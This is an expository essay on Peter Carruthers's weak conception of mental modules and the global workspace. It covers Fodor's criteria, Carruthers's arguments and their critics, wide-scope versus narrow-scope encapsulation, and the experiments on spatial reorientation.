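# Weak Modules and the Global Workspace in Peter Carruthers's Account of Thought

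## Fodor's modules and the global workspace

The philosopher of mind Peter Carruthers argues that the human mind consists largely of modules, separate processing systems that each have their own job. In his account, the modules share information through a global workspace, which has limited capacity and makes selected information available to many specialised systems at once. His criteria for a module are far weaker than those of Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who made the word a technical term in 1983, and critics doubt that such a weak notion has much content.

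Both ideas predate Carruthers's use of them. Fodor wanted to know how the mind divides into parts, and which parts psychology could hope to understand. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace in the 1980s to explain what consciousness does. Since 1998, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues have worked on a version of Baars's theory that specifies the neurons involved.

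### Fodorian modules

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, declined to define "module" and instead associated the word with a cluster of features. There are nine, and the glosses here largely follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009):

1. Domain specificity: the system takes inputs about one kind of subject matter, such as faces or sentences.
2. Mandatory operation: the right stimulus sets the system going, whether or not the person wants it to run.
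3. Limited central accessibility: the person cannot introspect the steps between input and output.
4. Fast processing: the job takes about half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: while it processes its input, the system cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind.
6. Shallow outputs: the results are cheap to compute and fairly general, at the level of "dog" and not of "proton".
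7. Fixed neural architecture: the system runs on brain circuitry of its own.
8. Characteristic breakdown: injury can take away one ability, such as recognising faces, and spare the rest.
9. Characteristic development: the ability appears in children at a typical pace and in a typical order.

A Fodorian module has most of these features, each "to some interesting extent", so modularity comes in degrees. Fodor thought encapsulation was perhaps the most important feature, and it helps to explain several of the others. A system that consults little information tends to be fast because it has less to process, and a system with no access to the person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to.

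Encapsulation, a limit on the information a system can use to answer a question, is easy to confuse with domain specificity, a limit on which questions it answers. A system that dealt only with faces, but could identify them using everything a person knew, would be domain specific and unencapsulated.

Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, explained encapsulation by comparing perception with reflexes and thought. If an old friend jabs a finger at your eyes, you blink, however certain you are that the friend would never hurt you, because that belief cannot affect the reflex. A chess move, by contrast, depends on whether the player wants to win and what they believe about the position and the opponent. Perception involves inference, as thought does, because the light reaching the eye does not settle what is out there and the visual system has to supply information of its own.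 But like a reflex, it is unaffected by most of what the person believes. Fodor pictured a module as a special-purpose computer that can use only its current input and the contents of a private database.

His shortest argument for this is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outwards. The line with the splayed fins looks longer, even after the viewer has measured both, and wanting the illusion to stop has no effect. The viewer knows the lines are equal and would say so or bet on it, but this knowledge does not reach the process that produces the look of the lines. This supports the fairly modest conclusion that some of what people know fails to affect some of what they see, and leaves open how much of their other knowledge affects what they see.

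Psychologists have found many cases in which outside information does seem to get into a module. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth form "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba" hear "da". A defender of Fodor can reply that the speech module takes input from both eyes and ears but is still closed to everything else. The double-flash illusion is harder to explain this way. Viewers who see one flash accompanied by two beeps report two flashes, and it is implausible that a single domain-specific system handles both flashes and beeps.

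Fodor also set three conditions for a real counterexample. The outside information must come from beyond the module's own database, it must change perception rather than a later judgement, and it must do so in ordinary conditions, not only when the stimulus is so poor that the person has to guess. The second condition has proved important. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one. When other researchers told participants to report only how far away the target looked, the effect disappeared, which suggests that the effort of throwing had changed people's judgements but not how far away the target looked to them.

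Psychologists have disputed whether the Müller-Lyer illusion depends on upbringing. A cross-cultural study from 1966 found Western adults more susceptible than others and hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari nearly immune, and many psychologists concluded that growing up among straight-edged buildings produces the illusion. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD*, assembled evidence against that conclusion. For instance, the illusion survives when the lines are curved or replaced by dots, according to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*. The dispute matters less for encapsulation than one might expect. Even if upbringing did shape the illusion, that would be a slow effect of experience on the visual system, and an adult who had measured the lines would still see them as unequal.

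### Reasoning and massive modularity

Fodor confined modules to what he called input systems, which handle perception and the understanding of language. He thought encapsulation made sense there because an animal needs to detect a predator quickly, and false alarms are less dangerous to it than seeing what it wants to see. But he argued that no encapsulated system could do the later work of weighing the evidence and settling what to believe.

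Fodor's argument rests on two properties of belief, which he drew from the way scientists confirm theories. Belief is isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows may bear on anything else. Someone who wonders whether a noise downstairs is a burglar may need to recall the neighbour's cat, the weather forecast and a remark their daughter made at breakfast, and nobody could have listed these facts in advance as relevant. Belief is also "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well a hypothesis is supported depends on features of the whole body of belief, such as how simple that body would be with the hypothesis added. A system that can consult only a small private database cannot form beliefs in either way. So if modules are encapsulated, the systems that form beliefs are not modules.

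The argument needs only the premise that ordinary reasoning ranges widely, so it holds even if, as one might object, everyday thinking is much less careful than science. Fodor himself drew the pessimistic conclusion that psychologists could hope to understand the modular systems but had made almost no progress on the rest.

Massive modularity is the thesis that the mind, including the systems for reasoning and deciding, consists wholly or largely of modules. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, among its first champions, argued that our ancestors faced recurrent problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates, and that specialised systems solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones. They concluded that natural selection would have produced a mind full of them. The philosopher Richard Samuels objected that a few general-purpose devices with access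 to a library of specialised programs might do just as well, and that a mind built like that would hardly count as massively modular.

Defenders of massive modularity use a looser notion of a module than Fodor's, because his argument about belief counts against their thesis if modules must be encapsulated in his sense. For the psychologists Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, a module is simply a functionally specialised mechanism. Carruthers, who has given the thesis its fullest defence, also drops Fodor's encapsulation requirement. As a result, two people can disagree about whether the mind is modular while meaning different things by "modular". Most psychologists would accept that the mind has some internal structure, but there is little consensus beyond that, as Barrett and Kurzban (2006) observed in *Modularity in cognition*.

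Fodor raised another problem for the idea that the mind is made only of specialists. The output of vision has to reach the right reasoning system. A possible cheat, for example, must go to one system and a possible meal to another. Whatever sorts these outputs must handle every kind of content, so it would be a general-purpose system, which massive modularity rules out. Barrett answered that no sorter is needed if perceptual systems put their results into a common pool and each reasoning system takes up whatever fits it, much as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape. Such a pool, open to every specialist, is close to what Baars had proposed for quite different reasons.

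### The global workspace

Baars started from the idea that the brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel and outside consciousness, such as one that recognises faces and another that tracks spatial orientation. He compared the workspace to a classroom blackboard and to a television station in a passage included in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009). Baars and Franklin (2003) describe it as a fleeting memory whose contents are broadcast to many unconscious networks. The broadcast lets systems with no direct connection use one another's results.

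The specialised systems can do a lot before any broadcast. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) describes an experiment in which people pressed a button with one hand if a number was larger than five and with the other if it was smaller. Just before each number, the experimenters flashed another one, too briefly and too well masked for anyone to see. The hidden number still sped up the response when it called for the same hand, and it produced activity in the motor cortex. People had unconsciously perceived the hidden number, compared it with five and prepared a movement. The amount of computation a task takes is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs the workspace. Working out 21 minus 8 requires conscious effort, even though it takes far less computation than recognising a face, which can happen without attention.

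An example from Dehaene's (2026) lecture course at the Collège de France, *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, illustrates how the workspace operates. You are driving, and you suddenly realise that the fuel light is on.

Specialised visual systems first process the light's colour, shape and position, while other systems process the road, the pressure on the pedals and the voice on the radio. In laboratory experiments with brief stimuli, this early activity lasts about 200 milliseconds and can be just as strong when the person does not see the stimulus.

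The results then compete for the workspace, which can hold only one of them at a time. Which one gets in depends mainly on the strength of the signal and the direction of attention. A driver can deliberately attend to the dashboard, or a sudden bright light can capture the driver's attention.

If the fuel light wins, its signal reaches neurons with long connections across the brain, which are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex. These neurons send signals back to the visual areas, which respond more strongly, and the loop sustains itself. The workspace neurons that code for the light become active together and inhibit the other workspace neurons. Dehaene calls this sudden shift ignition. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) reviews many experiments in which brain activity on seen and unseen trials diverges abruptly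 around 200 to 300 milliseconds.

Once the information is broadcast, memory systems can use it to retrieve the location of the last petrol station, evaluative systems to mark the situation as a nuisance or an emergency, motor systems to prepare a turn, and language systems to produce "we need petrol". The outputs of these systems, such as an image of the station by the roundabout, can then compete for the workspace, and the cycle starts again.

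The light may also fail to enter the workspace. A signal that is too weak stays subliminal, like the masked numbers. A strong signal can also fail to enter if attention is elsewhere. Dehaene calls such a signal preconscious. It produces plenty of activity in the visual system but no ignition. In one study, many participants absorbed in a visual task failed to notice a large black circle that appeared for 700 milliseconds where they were looking. The workspace can also be busy. When two targets follow each other quickly, people often miss the second while they are still taking in the first, an effect called the attentional blink.

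### Access and phenomenal consciousness

So far, "conscious" has referred to access consciousness, the availability of a mental state for reasoning, report and the control of action. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished this from phenomenal consciousness, the felt character of experience, such as what it is like to see the amber of the fuel light. The workspace cycle is primarily an account of access, because it describes how information about the light becomes available for speech, memory and planning.

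Some workspace theorists go further. Dehaene and Naccache postulate that global availability is what we experience as a conscious state, in which case explaining access leaves nothing more about consciousness to explain. Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme disagree. They suggest that a preconscious stimulus may already be phenomenally conscious even though the person cannot report it. There would then be something it is like to see the black circle, even for a person who would deny having seen it.

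It is hard to see how an experiment could decide between them, since the usual evidence that someone had an experience is that they report it. Experimenters have tried to do without reports, but the results are ambiguous. Mashour and colleagues discuss studies in which people had no task involving a stimulus but later said they had seen it. A late brain wave that had looked like the best marker of ignition was missing, while an earlier wave remained. Either the late wave reflects what people do with a percept after they have it, or the stimuli were visible but nobody had fully taken them in.

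### The systems that a workspace connects

Whichever way that dispute goes, a workspace needs processors to connect. Dehaene and Naccache begin by postulating that unconscious processing rests on many dedicated processors, or "modules", and they cite Fodor for this. They mention encapsulation, domain specificity and automatic operation as the marks of a module in psychology, and add that brain circuits partly reflect encapsulation and automatic operation. In his 2026 lectures, Dehaene still refers the audience to Fodor's book when he introduces Baars's processors.

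Yet Dehaene and Naccache attach five kinds of system to the workspace: perception, the control of movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. Only perception is clearly among the systems Fodor claimed were modular. Evaluation looks much more like the open-ended thinking he contrasted with modules, since judging how much a low fuel tank matters can depend on the time of day, the length of the journey and who is waiting at the other end. Even perception is hard to treat as encapsulated, because ignition depends on signals that travel from the workspace back into the visual system and change what happens there.

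Workspace theorists have borrowed Fodor's word "module", but they don't need everything he meant by it and perhaps couldn't use it all. The systems must be separate enough that a broadcast gives them new information, and open enough to use it. What else, if anything, must be true of a system before a workspace can connect it to others?

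## What Carruthers means by a module

Carruthers requires much less of a module than Fodor did, though how much less varies between his publications. In 2003 he still described modules as largely innate systems that could draw on only a little of what a person believes. By 2010 he required little more than that a module have its own function and be independent enough to be damaged or changed separately. But one of his main arguments for modules depends on limits to the information they use, so he brought back a weaker form of encapsulation after dropping Fodor's.

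### The definition from 2003 to 2010

In *Moderately massive modularity* (2003), Carruthers began with Fodor's list of the features of modules and removed those that a reasoning system could not have. Fodor's perceptual modules have their own transducers, devices such as the retina that turn light or sound into signals, and their outputs are shallow, which Carruthers takes to mean free of concepts. A system that reasons about other people's minds can have neither feature, because it has to take in beliefs and produce more beliefs. Carruthers kept most of the other features. On his account, modules work fast and automatically, break down in specific ways, develop on a characteristic schedule under considerable innate guidance, and run algorithms that other systems cannot access.

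He also kept encapsulation, which he took to limit a module's processing database, the stored information that the module can consult while it works on an input. In his view, encapsulation had never limited what a module could take as input. The philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny had objected that almost any knowledge can help someone spot a lie. In their example, Max's confederate says he drew money from their London bank today. Max may doubt him because it is a public holiday in London, or because somebody saw the confederate in New York at lunchtime.

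Carruthers replied that the module for understanding other minds needs no information about bank holidays. It contains the principle that people generally know what they have recently done, and it can query other systems about whether the man withdrew the money. If they return the answer that he didn't, because the banks were closed, the module takes this as a further input and outputs the conclusion that he is lying. The fact that the banks were closed thus affects the module's output without being in its database.

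A year later, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, Carruthers started instead from the everyday meaning of a module as an "isolable functional sub-component". A company with a modular organisation has units that work independently at different jobs. Someone with a modular hi-fi can buy the tape deck without the CD player, or replace one part without the others. He argued that calling the mind modular is informative even in this loose sense, because a person's memory of their own past might have been so bound up with the rest of the mind that no injury could remove it alone.

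Carruthers intended the loose notion only as a starting point for the inquiry. He expected the evidence to show that modules are also relatively encapsulated, that many are domain specific, that some use algorithms found nowhere else in the mind, and that innate factors guide their development to a significant degree. He also thought a module might be a clumsy assembly of older parts, some of them shared with other modules, because evolution has to build on what already exists, as it did when the penguin's flippers developed from wings.

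*The Architecture of the Mind* (Carruthers 2006) uses both a minimal and a fuller notion of a module. On page 2, Carruthers describes a module as "a dissociable functional component". In *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink* (2008), the philosopher Robert Wilson quotes this and Carruthers's remark that massive modularity would be an interesting thesis even if "module" just meant "component".

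Carruthers drops five features from Fodor's account of modules: proprietary transducers, shallow outputs, speed, significant innateness and encapsulation (p. 12). He thinks massive modularity would not be "remotely plausible" otherwise. Modules in his weaker sense are isolable systems with specific functions, and all or almost all of them are specific to one kind of subject matter. They operate whether or not the person wants them to, and they depend on specific brain structures, which may be scattered. Their internal workings may be inaccessible to the rest of the mind.

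The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by page 62, still in the first chapter, Carruthers had also dropped domain specificity, automatic operation and strict localisation in the brain. He dropped strict localisation because it would stop modules from sharing parts. The remaining properties are dissociability and inaccessibility.

His next definition restored a limit on information. In *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva*, the Spanish translation of a 2007 chapter, Carruthers (2008) proposed that a module is a distinct system with a specific task, whose operations are frugal in both the information they consult and the processing they require. In a 2008 abstract, *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, he wrote that modules "needn't be encapsulated", but still described them as computationally frugal, dissociable and inaccessible.

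Carruthers's most minimal definition of a module appears in *Massive modularity is consistent with most forms of neural reuse* (Ritchie and Carruthers 2010). A module in this sense has a specific function and can be damaged or changed separately from others, but need not be encapsulated, domain specific or innate. Ritchie and Carruthers were replying to Michael Anderson, who had argued that massive modularity must be false because the brain uses the same regions for many different tasks. They answered that whether this follows depends on what one means by a module.

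This seems close to the functional specialisation that Barrett and Kurzban defend in *Modularity in cognition*, but the two notions differ. Barrett and Kurzban hold that every module is domain specific, because a specialised mechanism can only process certain inputs, but they define a domain by the format of the information, not its subject matter. For example, a system for estimating number accepts anything that vision has already divided into separate objects, whether sheep or stones. When Carruthers says that modules need not be domain specific, he is talking about subject matter, so they hardly disagree on this point.

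Carruthers disagrees with Barrett and Kurzban about where functions come from. They use "function" in an evolutionary sense, meaning that natural selection shaped the mechanism because of its effects on survival and reproduction. Carruthers allows for learned modules, and suggests reading as an example. He also makes dissociability part of the definition, and they do not. A specialised mechanism that could not be damaged without also damaging its neighbours would therefore be a module by their definition but not by his. Barrett and Kurzban think that every system in the brain carries out some specific task, so it is not useful to ask whether a system is modular, and they would rather ask how each one works.

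### The arguments from design and from animals

The definition kept changing partly because of how Carruthers arrived at it. In *Practical reasoning in a modular mind* (2004), he started from the main arguments that people have given for modularity, and wrote, "A module will be whatever those arguments would warrant". Most people would instead define a module first and then look for modules in the mind. His approach ties the definition to evidence, although critics suspect that it leads to a notion too weak to be worth defending. The definition can also be no better than the arguments, and different arguments may support different notions. Carruthers acknowledged this last point and thought the final answer might have to be "a multiple one".

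His book relies on three arguments. The argument from design goes back to Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, who in 1962 imagined two watchmakers. One adds tiny parts one by one and may have to start again after an interruption. The other first builds small sub-assemblies and then joins them, so an interruption costs little. Carruthers applies the idea to the mind:

1. Biological systems are designed systems, which natural selection builds up in small steps.
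2. Complex systems of this kind need a modular organisation, with parts that can change separately.
3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the human mind is probably modular throughout.

Carruthers points out that nobody expects one organ to do the work of both the heart and the liver. He thinks we should likewise expect the mind to have different mechanisms for estimating numbers, predicting collisions and working out what other people think.

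If the argument works, it supports the hi-fi notion of a module, a part with its own job that can change while the others stay as they are. The argument does not limit the information a part can use. Carruthers also tries to derive inaccessibility from it. He reasons that if one system could observe another's inner workings, a change in the second would require a change in the first, and the two could not evolve separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this, because a monitoring mechanism might work the same way whatever the details of the process it monitored.

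Wilson tests the argument by replacing "biological" with other words. If the premises are about physical systems, the first premise is false, since nobody and nothing designed most physical systems. If they are about social systems, the first premise is true of some institutions but false of much of social life, and it is unclear what the second would mean. Wilson infers that the argument depends almost entirely on design and very little on complexity. Carruthers would then have to claim either that all biological systems are designed or that the human mind in particular is, and Wilson thinks both claims are problematic.

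Wilson also asks what happens if some biological systems extend beyond the body, as a termite colony's physiology arguably extends into its mound. If a module is just a component, the second premise is compatible with this, because a mound can be a component. A more demanding notion of a module makes the premise, and therefore the argument, harder to defend.

Other critics attack the second premise directly. The philosophers James Woodward and Fiona Cowie, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, note that evolution cannot change the number of an animal's lungs independently of other traits, because the same developmental processes make the whole body symmetrical. Brain growth seems similar, since evolution may not be able to enlarge one area without affecting others. *Structural flaws* (2008) adds that a modular mind need not be the best kind of mind, and that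 even if it were, this would not show that it had evolved. It concludes that the argument from design, taken as an argument about probabilities, is too weak to support the sort of modularity Carruthers has in mind.

These objections count most against a strong version of the premise, on which every part can change independently of every other. But livers and lungs have evolved in fairly different ways despite their shared development, so we can still expect the mind to have parts that are separable to some degree, which is more or less the weak notion of a module.

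The argument from animals takes up about 100 pages of the book, but Carruthers never sets it out in premises. In Wilson's reconstruction, animal minds are massively modular and human minds are incremental extensions of animal minds, so human minds are massively modular too.

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from specialised learning systems. A desert ant that has found food works out the distance and direction of its nest from its own movements and the position of the sun. It can use the result to carry food home or to return for more. Carruthers remarks that this calculation has almost nothing in common with learning English grammar. Experimenters also showed rats where food was in a rectangular box, disorientated them and put them back. The rats searched equally often in the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one, which has the same arrangement of long and short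 walls. They ignored strong scents and wall patterns that distinguished the two corners, although rats can use such cues in other situations.

The rats' behaviour looks like Fodor's encapsulation, at least while they are disorientated. The ant instead has a system that solves a special problem by a special method. Neither example shows quite what Carruthers needs. Domain specificity is not enough to make a system modular in his sense, nor is it among the features he finally requires.

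Wilson makes a similar complaint about the rest of the evidence. Research on the separate visual pathways for identifying and locating objects, for instance, shows that animal minds have a lot of internal organisation. But the scientists who produced this evidence, except for the psychologist Randy Gallistel in his work on animal navigation, did not present it as support for even a moderately strong modularity thesis. Most of the evidence also comes from animals between rats and primates, and some comes primarily from humans. Human data cannot be used to support claims about animals in an argument that is meant to reach a conclusion about humans.

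Wilson's other objection is to the step from animals to people. Although one small change will not turn a massively modular mind into another kind of mind, a long series of them could, just as it could remove any other trait. At least five million years separate us from the ancestors we share with other living animals. The argument therefore gives us some reason to expect modules in people, but we cannot infer from it how much of the human mind they make up.

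### The argument from tractability

Carruthers considers his remaining argument perhaps the most important. A process is computationally tractable if a brain can carry it out with the time, energy and memory that it has. The 2004 version runs as follows:

1. The mind works by computation.
2. Processes that are holistic, in that they depend on the whole of what a person believes, are computationally intractable.
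3. So the mind must consist wholly or largely of modular systems.

Fodor accepted both premises and agreed that the conclusion follows from them, but he took belief to be holistic, so he rejected the conclusion and was pessimistic about explaining how people form beliefs. Carruthers instead argues that since minds evidently work, they must be modular.

Carruthers also rejects Fodor's comparison between forming beliefs and doing science. He points out that scientists work over years, in teams, with notebooks, graphs and critics. Even if a community with those advantages can connect botany with astronomy, one person may not be able to do so in the few seconds they spend forming an ordinary belief.

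Checking whether a person's beliefs are consistent by writing out a truth table is an example of an intractable task. The table needs one row for every combination of true and false, so two beliefs need four rows, ten need 1,024, and 138 need 2¹³⁸, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Carruthers borrows the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's calculation that 20 billion years would not be enough to check every row for 138 beliefs, even if each row took only as long as light takes to cross a proton.

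People have far more than 138 beliefs, so a system that compared each new belief with every old one would have to consult too much information. A system can also fail by consulting only a little information but processing it in too complicated a way, as the truth table does with its 138 beliefs. Carruthers therefore says that a tractable system must be both information-frugal and processing-frugal.

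Encapsulation limits how much information a system has to consult. In 2004 Carruthers thought that tractability imposed "quite a tight encapsulation constraint", because a system that had to consult all of a person's beliefs, or even a significant part of them, would face an unmanageable explosion of possibilities. Tractability was the argument he valued most, but two years later he dropped encapsulation from his definition of a module.

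### A module for practical reasoning

Practical reasoning, or working out what to do, looks like a poor candidate for a module of any kind. It has to deal with food, rivals, weather and anything else an animal might want or need to take into account. To show that a module could do it, Carruthers describes a very simple system that some animals might have:

1. It takes the strongest current desire, which we can call P.
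2. It searches memory for a belief of the form "if Q, then P", or prompts other modules to produce one.
3. It checks whether Q is something the animal has a motor routine for, and whether current perception shows that the animal can do Q here and now. If so, the animal does Q.
4. If not, it looks for a belief of the form "if R, then Q" and treats R in the same way. It also looks for signs that Q is already happening or about to happen, in which case the animal only has to wait.
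5. If it has gone through more than a set number of these conditional beliefs without success, it stops and moves on to the next strongest desire.

Suppose an ape wants to eat a nut. The system retrieves the belief that if the ape cracks the shell, it can eat the nut. The ape knows how to crack shells but sees no stone nearby. The system searches again and finds the belief that if the ape goes to the stream bed, it can crack the shell. The ape can see the way to the stream, so it goes.

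Any belief could be an input to this system, because almost anything could be a means to something the animal wants. But the system can do little with its inputs. It can reason from "I want P" and "if Q, then P" to doing Q, link two conditionals into a chain, and query other systems for information. It cannot combine two beliefs into the belief that both are true. If the ape also believes that the stream is cold, that belief can enter the system but will have no effect unless it appears in a conditional that leads to something the ape wants. Carruthers calls this "de facto input-encapsulation".

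With a small addition, the system could also plan ahead. When it found something worth doing but couldn't do it yet, it would store the decision with a description of the right circumstances, and reactivate the decision when those circumstances arose.

Carruthers thinks this system would plainly be a module. It could be dissociable, have an evolved function, develop under genetic guidance and have its own basis in the brain. Its limited processing should also make it tractable, although he admits that intuitions about tractability are notoriously unreliable. Human practical reasoning has no such obvious limits, and he explains it as a simple system like this one supplemented by language and inner speech.

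### Narrow-scope and wide-scope encapsulation

In 2004 Carruthers still called the practical-reasoning module encapsulated because he distinguished its inputs, which could be anything, from its processing database, which was small. In 2007 he concluded that this distinction did not work.

It is hard to decide which information belongs to a module's database. Carruthers considers counting whatever sets the system going as input, and everything it uses afterwards as part of the database. But modules send each other requests, so each module's database would then include the results of many others. Another proposal limits the database to information reserved for one system, but he sees no reason why several modules should not share a memory store. The database also can't be whatever information the system has to consult, since the practical-reasoning module has to look for conditional beliefs,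 which can be about anything. Finally, he considers including what a system looks up for itself and excluding what it requests from other systems. He replies that the practical-reasoning module might well search memory for itself, and that this would not make its task any less tractable.

Research on simple heuristics, the quick rules of thumb people use to make judgements, raises the same difficulty. When people have to say which of two German cities is larger, one such rule is to use whatever has best predicted size in the past. Someone who thinks large cities have football teams in the top division will try to recall which of the two has one, while someone who thinks large cities have more crime will try to recall crime rates. The rule uses very little information on any occasion, but which information it uses depends on the person's other beliefs, and in principle it could be anything.

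Carruthers rejects the idea that each such judgement creates a temporary module with its own small database. He considers it for the understanding of speech, where what someone has just heard affects which beliefs come to mind. A module that depended on the exact history of one conversation might exist only once, and a science needs to study things that recur.

His solution is to distinguish two ways of reading the claim that most of the information in the mind cannot affect a system:

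- A system has narrow-scope encapsulation if, for most of the information in the mind, no run of the system can draw on that information.
- A system has wide-scope encapsulation if no run of the system can draw on most of the information in the mind.

The definitions of narrow-scope and wide-scope encapsulation use nearly the same words, but "most" and "no run" come in a different order. Suppose that a mind contains 1,000 beliefs. A system with narrow-scope encapsulation might have a fixed database of ten, so the other 990 can never affect it, however often it runs. A system with wide-scope encapsulation might be able to look up any of the 1,000 but have to stop after ten. At least 990 beliefs play no part in any given run, but these can change from run to run, so the system could use every belief in the mind over a hundred runs.

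Any system with narrow-scope encapsulation also has the wide-scope kind, since a system that can only ever use ten beliefs cannot use more than ten in one run. The reverse does not hold. Both systems in the example make ten look-ups, but the wide-scope system also has to find the right ten without examining the other 990. If it had to search every belief to find them, the limit of ten would not reduce the work. Carruthers suggests that memory might be searchable by content, so that a request for conditionals ending in P would retrieve only those.

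The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the wide-scope limit as an inability to use all outside information. A system that consulted 999 of the 1,000 beliefs would meet that description. Carruthers's version is considerably stricter, since he says the system cannot use "most" outside information and elsewhere says it uses only a small subset.

### Whether wide-scope encapsulation is encapsulation

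The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that the name is misleading, because a system with only wide-scope encapsulation is unencapsulated in Fodor's sense. Fodor explains the Müller-Lyer illusion by saying that the visual system has no access to the result of measuring the lines. That explanation does not work for a system with only wide-scope encapsulation, which might use one of its ten look-ups to retrieve the result. Wide-scope encapsulation alone therefore would not predict whether the illusion persisted, since that would depend on how the system searched.

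Carruthers can reply that this is the limit a reasoning system needs. A wide-scope system can reach any belief that turns out to be relevant, so it can handle the isotropic side of belief, which a small fixed database could not. It handles the Quinean side less well, because judging the simplicity of a whole body of belief seems to require examining all of it, and a system that stops after ten look-ups could at best estimate the answer. Wide-scope encapsulation therefore implies that people never weigh a hypothesis against everything they believe, even when it seems to them that they do.

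A more serious problem is that tractability may not require even this much. Samuels argues that a tractable system only has to avoid using all the information in the mind; it does not have to be unable to use it. A system with no fixed limit might nearly always stop early because it had found a good enough answer. Carruthers's stopping rules would guarantee that the search ended in time, but a brain might not need that guarantee.

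Even if every process in the mind has wide-scope encapsulation, the mind need not consist of modules. A single general-purpose reasoner that consulted ten beliefs at a time would meet the requirement. To show that the mind has many separate processors, Carruthers needs the argument from design or some other evidence. In 2007 he also appealed to artificial intelligence, where he believed nearly everyone had converged on collections of task-specific systems that query one another. That evidence is weaker now, because the leading AI systems use large neural networks that engineers train as a whole, without first dividing the work by task.

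Carruthers no longer requires modules to have narrow-scope encapsulation, which is the kind he means when he writes that they "needn't be encapsulated". He still requires wide-scope encapsulation, which he usually calls frugality. But if his argument is right, every mental process has to be frugal, including any that are not modular, so frugality cannot be what makes something a module. Only specific function and dissociability are left to distinguish modules from the rest of the mind.

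## How thought works with modules, imagery and inner speech

The practical-reasoning module described above can work out how to get at a nut, but it cannot combine two beliefs to draw a conclusion. People do this all the time, with beliefs about subjects as different as walls, bus times and other people's feelings. Carruthers has given two accounts of how a mind made of modules could do this. In 2002 he proposed that the language module builds sentences out of what the other modules produce. His later account relies on the global workspace and on mental rehearsal, which means activating a plan for an action or utterance without carrying it out. Inner speech still matters in the later account, but other kinds of image can serve some of the same functions.

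### Sentences that combine the outputs of modules

In the 2002 proposal, perceptual modules feed a layer of conceptual modules, which form beliefs and desires about particular subjects, such as the layout of a place or what someone else is thinking. The conceptual modules then send their results, one at a time, to practical reasoning.

Carruthers thought that the language module was well placed to combine these results. People can talk about many subjects, so the system that produces speech must receive the outputs of many conceptual modules. Grammar also lets a speaker join words from any of them. Suppose that one module produces the thought that a toy is near a long wall, and another the thought that it is near the blue wall. If both are about the same wall, the language module can form the sentence "The toy is near the long blue wall". Because language is an input system as well as an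 output system, the person can say the sentence silently and take it in again. The conceptual modules can then work on a thought that none of them could have formed alone.

Critics pointed out that the brain combines information without language in many places, as when vision brings together shape and position. Carruthers replied in *Modularity, language, and the flexibility of thought* that he meant his claim about language to cover only the step between the conceptual modules and practical reasoning. He also allowed that memory might keep everything a person knows about a neighbour in one file, whatever module it came from. Without language, though, the person could draw further conclusions from the file only by running each item through its own module.

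The anthropologist Scott Atran suggested that the module for understanding other minds might do the combining instead. Carruthers answered that this module does not seem to have access to the person's own beliefs. In many experiments people have confidently given false explanations of their own behaviour, which suggests that they interpret themselves much as they interpret others. The language module, by contrast, must have access to many of a person's beliefs, since people can state them.

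Carruthers added a system that generates suppositions, because combining existing thoughts would not explain how people come up with new ones. For example, seeing a curved banana weakly activates a child's concept of a telephone, and the child forms the sentence "The banana is a telephone". Other modules work out what would follow, such as that the child could ring grandma on it and that it would have buttons down the middle. The child keeps the consequences that suit the game and ignores the fact that this telephone would squash.

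### The reorientation experiments

The main experimental evidence for the proposal came from studies of how animals and people orient themselves. The first was the rat experiment described earlier, which the psychologist Ken Cheng published in 1986. His disorientated rats seemed to use only the shape of the box, so they confused the correct corner with the diagonally opposite one.

Cheng tested only three rats in each experiment, and they searched slightly more often in the correct corner. They might have used the patterns a little, or kept some sense of direction while he carried them about. Hermer and Spelke (1996) report in *Modularity and development* that the difference disappeared when two other researchers disorientated rats more thoroughly in 1988.

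The psychologists Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke tried a similar task with children aged 18 to 24 months. Each child watched someone hide a toy in a corner of a white room about four feet by six. A parent then covered the child's eyes and turned the child round slowly. The children searched the correct corner and the opposite one equally often. They still did so when the experimenters covered one of the short walls with bright blue fabric, although the blue wall distinguished the two corners.

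Adults did much better. Of 16 students, 8 first chose the correct corner of the white room and 7 the opposite one, as one would expect if they could use only the room's shape. In the room with the blue wall, 14 chose correctly on the first trial and all 16 did so on the second and third.

Children begin to solve the hardest version of the task, in which the toy is to the left or right of the coloured wall, at about the age of six. Hermer tested many abilities in children aged five to seven. Success correlated with using "left" and "right" in their own speech, but not with age, non-verbal intelligence, vocabulary size or even understanding of spatial words. This fits the idea that language combines information about shape and colour. But solving the task and using these words might also depend on parts of the brain that happen to mature at the same time.

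Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, therefore tried to interfere with language in adults. Sixteen students listened to a recording of newspaper articles and repeated the words as they heard them, a task called shadowing. Meanwhile, an experimenter hid a bunch of keys in a corner of the room with the blue wall. The students closed their eyes, turned round at least ten times, opened their eyes and pointed to where they thought the keys were. Each student searched for the keys in this way four times while shadowing and four times in silence.

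In silence, they nearly always used the blue wall. While shadowing, they behaved like the rats and the toddlers. They still favoured the two corners with the right shape, but they chose corners with the right colour no more often than chance.

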